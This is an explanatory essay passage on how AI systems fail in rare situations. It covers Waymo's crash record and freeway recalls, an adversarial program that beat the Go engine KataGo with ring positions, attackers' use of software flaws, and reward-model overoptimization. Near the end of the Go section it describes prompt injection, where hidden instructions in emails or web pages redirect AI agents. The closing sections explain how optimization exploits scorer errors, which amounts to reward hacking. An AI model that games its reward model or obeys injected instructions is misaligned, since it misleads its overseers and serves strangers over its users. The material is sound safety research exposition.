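With only three serious crashes, luck could have played a part. If Waymo's cars averaged 8.8 serious crashes over this distance, they would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If they averaged 0.62, they would have three or more only 2.5% of the time. These two averages are the ends of a 95% confidence interval. Compared with the 58 expected crashes, they correspond to reductions of 85% and 99%. The same calculation for all injury crashes gives a reduction of about 79% to 85%.

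These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. The benchmark would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. If Waymo had overestimated the human rate of serious crashes by a factor of two, its three serious crashes would compare with 29 expected from human drivers, still a reduction of about 90%. Without the adjustment for unreported injury crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%.

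A common objection is that the benchmark is too easy to beat because it includes drunk, exhausted and texting drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, and that it knows of no public data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive, which would be needed to calculate their crash rate. The objection and the reply are both fair, but someone choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi with a careful driver would still want a comparison with sober, attentive drivers.

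Human drivers also have older cars on average, but this seems to explain little of the difference. An insurance study covering 25 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than among those from model years 2018 to 2021. Robotaxis sometimes travel with nobody inside to get hurt, but this can't matter very much either. Airbags inflate whether or not a Waymo car has passengers, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were also down by 82%.

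Some weaknesses are harder to dismiss. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and none of its cities in the comparison gets much snow. It also counts a crash as serious only once a police report says so, and marks the others "unknown". In June 2026, Waymo (2026) published figures for the first 220 million miles that imply about 50 expected serious crashes and three observed. The next 50 million miles or so added eight to the expected total and apparently none to the observed total. That may be a real improvement, or some police reports may not have arrived yet.

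Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check much of it. The crash counts come from federally required reports, and Waymo lets anyone download the data. Carol Flannagan, a professor at the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, said the consistent results across cities support the conclusions, though her comment appears in Waymo's announcement.

### Severe crashes in ordinary situations

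A car that drives past a loading school bus can still be much safer than a human driver, in large part because severe crashes, though rare, usually happen in ordinary situations. By Waymo's benchmark, a human driver in these cities has a serious crash about once every 4.7 million miles. Often, someone has run a red light, followed too closely, or turned left without seeing a motorcycle.

Waymo's breakdown of injury crashes fits this explanation.

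| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Observed with Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing paths at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
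| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Intersections account for nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided. Drivers go through dozens of them on an ordinary day, and doing so safely mostly takes attention and a sensible speed. A computer has a large advantage there because it is never drunk or distracted by a phone, even if it sometimes responds incorrectly to a traffic cone.

Rear-end crashes are now about half of Waymo's total. The table counts crashes regardless of fault, so it combines crashes where a Waymo hit the vehicle in front with those where another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. A careful driver can prevent far more of the first kind than the second.

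The crash types describe how the vehicles collided, which only roughly indicates how familiar the situation was, since a very strange event can happen at an intersection. The category closest to unusual events is crashes that follow an earlier collision, as when a Nissan threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. Waymo's advantage is smaller in these crashes, and it is not statistically significant for those severe enough to inflate an airbag (30 expected, 19 observed). This could mean that the cars handle unusual events less well, or that no driver can do much when a wreck ends up in front of them.

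Waymo's cars still hurt people in ordinary places, including near schools, where children are among the most predictable hazards a driver meets. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into a crash that injured one child that January.

### How bad could the cars be in strange situations?

Waymo's overall record limits how dangerous its cars can be in strange situations, but the limit depends on how much harm such situations cause when people drive. If 5% of serious human crashes happened in situations that would be strange for a Waymo car, human drivers would have had about 2.9 such crashes over the 271 million miles. Even if all three of Waymo's serious crashes happened in such situations, its cars would be only about as dangerous in them as human drivers. With 8.8 crashes, the upper end of the confidence interval, they would be three times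 as dangerous.

If the true share is 1%, the limit is much looser. Human drivers would have had about 0.6 crashes in strange situations, and Waymo's cars could be five times as dangerous in those situations based on the observed count, or 15 times at the upper end. So the cars could be far worse than human drivers in strange situations and still have this record, as long as those situations cause very little of the harm on today's roads.

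The record also doesn't show how much of the remaining harm occurs in rare situations. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes, 95 in ordinary situations and five in rare ones, and a self-driving car would prevent 98% of the ordinary crashes but none of the rare ones. The car would have 1.9 ordinary crashes and five rare ones, a reduction of 93%, which is close to Waymo's figure. Rare situations would account for 72% of its serious crashes, up from 5%, even though it handled them as well as people do. A rising share of harm in rare situations can therefore be a sign that a system has become safer. Engineers can use that share to decide what to work on next, but it is no reason to prefer human drivers.

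### Why deaths remain unsettled

Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to claim a statistically significant reduction in deaths. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, shows how many miles such comparisons require. The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher.

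Waymo has driven almost exactly that distance, and its driverless cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo car and was then struck by another vehicle. Waymo's comparison counts three serious crashes, a category that includes fatal ones, so at most three were fatal unless a police report is missing. Two of the three match the locations of the known fatal crashes. If they are the same crashes, most of the worst harm in Waymo's record began with somebody else's driving and had little to do with the cars' trouble with unusual scenes.

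A fleet with no deaths needs about 275 million miles to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, and a fleet with two deaths needs about 580 million. Waymo drives more than four million miles a week, so it could reach that total around the end of 2027 if nobody else dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take Waymo about 40 years at its present pace.

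The national rate implies about three deaths in 271 million miles, so Waymo's two deaths are not evidence of an improvement. They are also poor evidence against one, because the national rate is an unsuitable benchmark. It includes rural highways, and it counts each death once regardless of how many vehicles were in the crash, whereas Waymo's two deaths are counted because one of its cars was among several vehicles involved.

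The reduction in serious injuries gives some reason to expect fewer deaths, since speeding, drinking and distraction contribute heavily to both. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these crashes involve only the mistakes that people make, so simulating them could not have revealed a failure such as a car driving away with a pedestrian underneath it.

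### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. In 2026, the cars repeatedly entered freeway lanes closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, describes a couple whose robotaxi sped through a construction zone that month with police in pursuit.

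Waymo found that the cars had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard, or both. Moving away from a hazard on a freeway is normally wise, but here it could take a car into a lane with workers and heavy machinery.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents, and in June it recalled all 3,871 cars that could use freeways without a driver. A software update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed a car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote workers more scope to help. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update.

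The problem returned in October, with eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November Waymo changed its software again, this time to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Wilkins reports that three cars entered coned-off lanes three days later.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the department cited an incident on 5 November in which three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a second incident, in which a Waymo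 car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo also took its cars off freeways in every other city. California's ban will last until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. It had no permanent remedy at the end of the month, and Waymo's interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision occurred. Waymo had finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November.

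None of the closed-lane incidents is known to have led to a collision. Waymo says no collisions resulted from those in the autumn, and the June filing describes none from those in the spring.

### What a near miss is worth

This may mean that errors in unusual situations usually do little harm. An earlier Waymo recall supports that view. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* concerns cars that ran into chains, gates and similar barriers, the sort of thin or oddly shaped objects that software might misjudge. None of those collisions injured anyone.

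But a near miss can also be an early warning. In 1931 the American safety engineer Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major workplace injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Many managers concluded that reducing the small accidents would reduce the large ones in proportion. That is true only if small and large accidents have the same causes. Scraping a gate in a car park at walking pace is weak evidence of how a car will behave on a freeway. But when a car enters a construction lane at speed, most of the conditions for a fatal crash are already present, and the outcome may depend on whether anyone is standing in the lane.

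The absence of collisions may also depend on a second safeguard. A Waymo car that has wrongly entered a closed lane can still detect a worker and brake, much as Waymo said its cars could still avoid children while passing a bus. If that ability is reliable, good design partly explains the lack of collisions. If the car is going too fast to stop, or the lane is blocked on both sides, avoiding a collision is luck. The June update made cars slow down in suspected construction zones, which suggests that Waymo did not want to rely on last-moment braking. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a similar problem with floods, where cars could detect a flooded lane on a fast road but slow down without stopping.

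The spring and autumn recalls list 24 entries into closed lanes, too few to show how much of the absence of collisions was luck. If the entries had been independent, 24 without a collision would rule out, with 95% confidence, a collision rate above about 12% per entry. They weren't independent, since seven cars made the same mistake in the Bay Area on a single day. Counting each group that shared a date as one event leaves at most 12 events and raises the limit to about 22%, so the danger could be anywhere from negligible to about one collision in every five events.

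Suppose, for illustration, that each entry into a closed lane had a one in ten chance of ending in a serious crash. The 24 entries in the seven months from April to November would then have caused 2.4 serious crashes on average. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent one serious crash every eight days compared with human drivers, or about 26 in seven months. By that comparison, the closed lanes would be a minor problem. Even if all 24 entries had caused serious crashes, the fleet would have had roughly as many serious crashes as human drivers.

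The same 2.4 crashes are a large number next to Waymo's own record of three serious crashes in 271 million miles. One kind of situation, on roads that make up a small part of the service, would have nearly doubled the total harm in seven months. The earlier comparison matters most to a regulator deciding whether to allow robotaxis at all. This one matters most when the decision is whether to allow them on freeways next week, because the cars can stay off freeways and still prevent crashes on city streets.

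Waymo argues against waiting for perfect cars, citing a RAND modelling study in which introducing slightly better-than-human cars early prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. Waymo's figures for city streets show a much larger improvement over human drivers than that argument requires, but the company has yet to publish a comparison showing that its cars are better than human drivers on freeways.

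## A superhuman Go program beaten by positions it almost never meets

Waymo's cars met closed freeway lanes only as often as there were roadworks, because the crews weren't trying to catch them out. An opponent who knows about a weakness can make the situation that exposes it happen far more often. Researchers showed this with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go much better than any human. They trained an opponent that loses to amateurs but beat KataGo in 97% of games by leading it into a kind of position that ordinary play almost never produces.

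### When an opponent chooses the situation

In the earlier hypothetical example of expected harm, one decision in 1,000 was rare, and each rare decision did 200 units of harm on average, so the overall average was about 0.2 units per decision. If an opponent can make every decision a rare one, the average rises to 200 units, about 1,000 times as much, even though the system has not changed.

Suppose the same situation came up naturally only once in a billion decisions. It would add 0.2 units of harm per million decisions, compared with 999 from routine errors, and a sensible developer would ignore it. A test on a million random decisions would have only one chance in 1,000 of including it. But an opponent who could bring it about every time would still cause 200 units of harm per decision, because its natural frequency would no longer matter. The opponent would pick the situation where the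 error rate times the harm per error is highest.

Such opponents don't have to be common. If one user in 1,000 is hostile and always produces the situation, that situation makes up 0.1% of decisions and causes 200,000 units of harm per million decisions, as in the original table.

The opponent has to find the weakness, be able to trigger it, and have a reason to do so. Sometimes this is easy. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilized robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods, which hardly ever happens by accident. An automated search for high-scoring options can also find weaknesses without a hostile party.

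### How researchers trained the attacker

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The program KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

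KataGo trained by playing against a copy of itself. The copy always tried to win, but it had the same blind spots as KataGo, so it was unlikely to take advantage of them. Self-play can therefore leave weaknesses in practice, even though idealized versions of it provably arrive at a strategy that nobody can exploit.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program only to beat KataGo. It started with random moves and played against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with weak versions from early in KataGo's training and moving to stronger ones as it started to win. It learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights.

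A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The weakness depended largely on the scoring rules, since human players would normally have agreed to remove the attacker's hopeless stones before counting. After the team added a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

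The researchers trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones, and the attacker then encircles the ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but takes none of them. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the whole ring, a loss large enough to decide the game.

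At 4,096 visits per move, a setting Wang and colleagues consider much stronger than the best human players, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games without the passing rule and 95.7% of 1,052 games with it. More search helped, but the attacker still won 36 of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The attacker is otherwise a poor Go player, and even amateurs beat it. Its plan fails against anyone who notices the danger, so a sensible opponent has little reason to try it, which is probably why the weakness stayed hidden. Nobody has published how often such rings arise in normal games, but many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness.

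### A person repeats the trick

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the team. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

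Other people have since used the ring to beat several more top Go programs. The attacking program did much worse when it faced programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine could adapt because he understood the idea, whereas the attacking program had learned to predict KataGo's replies, and the other programs replied differently.

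### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits by using a slightly different ring.

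In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this defence on later networks and tried two of their own. They trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New version of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
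| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring from a separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Network of a different design | New version of the ring | 65,536 | 78% |

By December 2023 KataGo had trained on ring positions for a year, but it still lost to a new version of the ring attack and to an unrelated "gift" attack. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. It then needs to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. Wu added examples of both attacks to the training data in February 2024, but an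 attack using a larger ring beat the May 2024 network in more than half of the games.

**Repeated attack and defence.** For nine rounds, the team alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final version of KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had already seen. The last attacker, which it had not yet trained against, beat it 42% of the time at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

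KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, one that fails for large rings. The team trained a new program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of top human players, but a retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games. The team now suspects that the training method causes the weakness, because a program that only plays itself may never explore positions with large rings.

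These defences made attacks harder. Attackers needed more computing power, and they often won less when the defended program searched more. Training against one fixed attack also worked well and took little computing power, but the attacker could always train again.

The results also suggest that engineers cannot count on fixing a whole family of failures at once. Training KataGo on one version of the ring did not reliably protect it from the next, even though a person would see all these rings as one danger and a beginner could learn to watch for it from a single explanation.

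### After 2024

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues thought a large enough collection of attacks might make full protection possible, but producing the attacks was the bottleneck. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. They also mention another team's program, which combines the two network designs and resisted ring positions better, but not completely.

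Later research has applied the idea to other systems. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a way to find, without training an attacker, situations in which a game-playing program fails. This would make the search take much less computation. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models that predict moves in board games. One of its attacks picks the legal move that makes the model most likely to reply with an illegal one, and the paper uses randomly chosen moves as a baseline.

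The closest parallel to the Go defences is in *AutoDojo* (2026), which studies AI agents that read emails, web pages and other material from strangers. An attacker can hide instructions there for the agent to follow. Some defences try to detect the malicious text, but the attacker can keep rewording it until it gets through. The defences that held up best restrict where an agent may get the details of an action, such as the recipient of a payment, so they don't need to recognize the attack. A Go program has no obvious equivalent, because any legal move might be a good one.

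### How much depends on practice?

The attacker in these experiments had unusual advantages. It could play against a copy of KataGo as often as it liked, nobody was watching for suspicious games, and KataGo did not change. Someone trying to get past a bank's fraud detector might have a few dozen attempts before the bank noticed, and the bank could change the detector between attempts.

Training the ring attacker took about 2,200 days of computing on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. That is roughly 53,000 hours, or $53,000 at an assumed price of a dollar an hour. Few people would pay that to win a game of Go, but a successful fraud might bring in far more. The attack also has to be paid for only once, since people could use the ring for free after it became known.

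Limiting access to a system also gives it only partial protection. Pelrine's success against an unfamiliar bot suggests that an attacker could practise on a public system and then use the same strategy against a private one of similar design. However, the attacking program won few games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which is evidence against such transfer, at least when no person is involved. Being able to practise on a close copy of the target makes an attacker much more dangerous.

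Many rare situations are also hard for an attacker to create. Nobody can cause a blizzard to confuse a robotaxi, and few people would step in front of one to test its brakes. Go is close to the worst case in this respect, because the rules let the opponent place a stone on almost any empty point, and one player's loss is always the other's gain.

### What real attackers use

Computer crime offers the best evidence on what attackers do when they have a choice, and it suggests they mostly rely on ordinary weaknesses. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

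This suggests that attackers don't usually need exotic failures like the ring. But the NCSC also warned that AI agents can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Forgotten keys are a familiar kind of mistake, yet ordinary users almost never come across them, so they do no harm until somebody looks. An attacker who searches for them makes an ordinary weakness matter more often, just as the Go attacker did with an unusual one.

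Records of software flaws give a rough idea of how selective attackers are. Security organizations recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, and *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that researchers found most of them with AI's help. Attackers are known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%, a share that *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes as stable. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) gave a similar figure in July for flaws that AI discovered.

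Most recorded flaws therefore seem to do no harm, which supports the reply that rare errors usually do little harm. But the same figures show that harm is concentrated in a very small share of flaws. Microsoft researchers Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, found that attackers concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. However, being among the 1.4% doesn't make a flaw unusual in kind. Attackers may choose it because the software is widely used and the flaw is easy to exploit.

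The percentage is unreliable. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks both counts, deliberately does not calculate it, because the number of recorded flaws has grown partly as more organizations were allowed to record them. Lists of exploited flaws also miss some. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on the security company VulnCheck's decoy copies of a medical records system. Attackers were using five new flaws within 24 hours of their official listing, but the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws included none of them.

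A stable share of a growing total also means that attackers use more flaws. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google's much narrower count of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Zero-days, the flaws that attackers use before a fix is available, rose from eight a month to 11. If the total includes them, as seems likely, they were still more than half of it in 2026. Attackers do use weaknesses that defenders have not had a chance to repair, even if most of the attacks the NCSC saw did not require them.

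Attackers have little reason to search for an obscure weakness when they can use an easy one, such as a forgotten key. KataGo had no easy weakness, since nobody could beat it by playing well, so the researchers had to find an obscure one. As organizations fix ordinary mistakes, unusual ones will probably account for a larger share of successful attacks.

AI may make obscure weaknesses easier to find. On 1 December 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organizations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the exercise contained no deliberately planted flaw for the models to exploit.

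## Choosing the best-scoring answer: how optimization finds rare errors

The researchers who trained the Go attacker were looking for KataGo's weaknesses. A developer can run into this kind of weakness without an attacker, just by generating many options and keeping the one with the highest score.

Suppose a company uses a scoring model to rate a chatbot's answers. The scores are accurate except for one answer in 10,000, which gets a far higher score than any accurately scored answer. The chatbot writes n answers to each question, and the user sees only the one with the top score, a method called best-of-n sampling. The user therefore sees an overrated answer whenever the n candidates include one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

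The damage depends on how bad the overrated answers are. The table gives quality in standard deviations above the chatbot's average answer, assuming quality is normally distributed. In one column the overrated answers are of average quality, and in the other each does 100 units of harm.

| Candidates (n) | Chance that the winner is overrated | Average quality if overrated answers are average | Average quality if they are harmful |
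|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.9 | −6.6 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 | −62 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.0 | −100 |

Quality peaks at about 900 candidates in the first case and about 40 in the second. With 1,000 candidates in the second case, the company would do better to show an answer picked at random than the highest-scoring one.

Best-of-n leaves the chatbot unchanged. Reinforcement learning, the other common method, adjusts the chatbot over repeated rounds to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the scoring model initially overrated one in 10,000 of the chatbot's answers, and each round doubled the odds of such an answer, most of its answers would be overrated after 14 rounds.

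### Reward models and overoptimization

In practice, most scoring models are reward models. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a model to predict the choice. The model's score is a measurable proxy for what people want. According to an adage known as Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels and then optimized a language model against each proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

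To compare amounts of optimization, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model has moved from its starting point. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the new model gives, and is measured in nats. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 nats for the better of two answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

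With d for the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly overoptimization erodes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

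This decline is much gentler than the one in the invented example. If the gold score peaked at 900 candidates, then by the formula it would return to its starting level only at about 30 billion, whereas the invented scorer lost all its gains by 100,000. That suggests the proxies made errors of many sizes, not just a few enormous ones.

Larger proxies led to better gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every proxy, so the improvement came from a smaller β, which also made the gold score peak later. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

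Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates per question. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, more search brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization. The gain also grows slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%.

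The formula fitted well even when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the preferences. But the theory behind it assumes that true quality follows a normal distribution. The formula also describes average gains, so a model could follow it closely and still give a dangerous answer once in a million questions.

### How the tail of the error matters

Developers often try to prevent overoptimization by penalizing divergence from the original model, hoping that the reward model is accurate near its training data. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail completely. The paper treats the proxy score as the sum of true value and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential, a model can raise its average score without limit while staying arbitrarily close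 to the original model and making no real improvement.

The proof changes how often the model gives its most overrated answers. Suppose answers overrated by more than t become a fraction 10/t of the output, and all other answers keep their old proportions relative to one another. The average score rises by at least 10, because error adds more than t to the score of each answer in that fraction. The table compares the divergence this change requires when the chance of an error above x is x⁻³, a heavy tail, and when it is e⁻ˣ, a light tail.

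| Boost answers overrated by more than | Their new share of output | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the heavy-tailed case, the change in the second row requires less divergence than picking the better of two answers. The model behaves as before 99% of the time, and its entire gain in score comes from the other 1%. With the light tail, raising the average by 10 requires at least 7.6 nats of divergence.

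Kwa and colleagues proved that optimization helps when the error is light-tailed and independent of true value. As the penalty shrinks, the true value of the best policy grows without limit, if true value has no upper bound. They found the same split between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors when they kept only answers whose score passed a high threshold. With a sufficiently heavy-tailed error, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error, so the answers that pass are no better than average. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) stresses that the relative heaviness of the two tails matters most. Optimization stays useful if true value has a heavier tail than the error, and can become harmful as the error's tail grows heavier.

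The theorem shows only that a bad policy exists close to the starting point. Training might not reach that policy, and Kwa and colleagues think the score and divergence would more likely both keep growing. Best-of-n is also less exposed to this failure, because it can make any given answer at most n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n.

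Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 answers written by a chatbot, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Its scores on random strings of text were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing like the extreme cases in the theorem. Producing the highest-scoring text it found 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. However, the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, and later reward models may have different tails.

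Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety either. Gao and colleagues still saw overoptimization, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this was because error and true value were not independent. They describe a scorer that is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for those within one standard deviation of the average. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero. But among answers scoring 5 or more, mediocre ones with lucky errors outnumber those that deserve the score by more than 10,000 to one. Light-tailed errors can therefore dominate the selection when they depend on an answer's true value.

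A developer can remove heavy tails by capping the score, but extreme scores sometimes reflect real outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades stocks. If its reward is capped in both directions, the program has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one when both are beyond the cap.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

Search can lead a system into situations that its developers did not test. An agent that takes many steps in a row can also get there through its own mistakes.

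In imitation learning, a program can learn to drive by copying recordings of a skilled driver, who nearly always stays in the middle of the lane. One small steering error takes the program towards the kerb. That situation may be easy for any human, but the recordings contain few examples of it to copy, so the program is more likely to make another error.

Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that if a learner imitating an expert errs with probability e in the situations the expert meets, and each step carries a penalty of at most 1, the learner's total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to eT². For e = 0.001 and T = 100, that limit is 10. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do produce this quadratic growth.

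*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) derives the expected number of errors for a learner that never recovers from its first one. If the chance of a first error at each step is e, the chance that it comes at step t is e(1 − e)^(t−1), and the learner gets that step and every later one wrong. With e = 0.001 and T = 100 steps, 9.5% of runs contain an error, and those runs average about 51 errors each. The expected number across all runs is therefore about 4.9, which is half the upper limit but far more than the 0.1 given by multiplying e by T.

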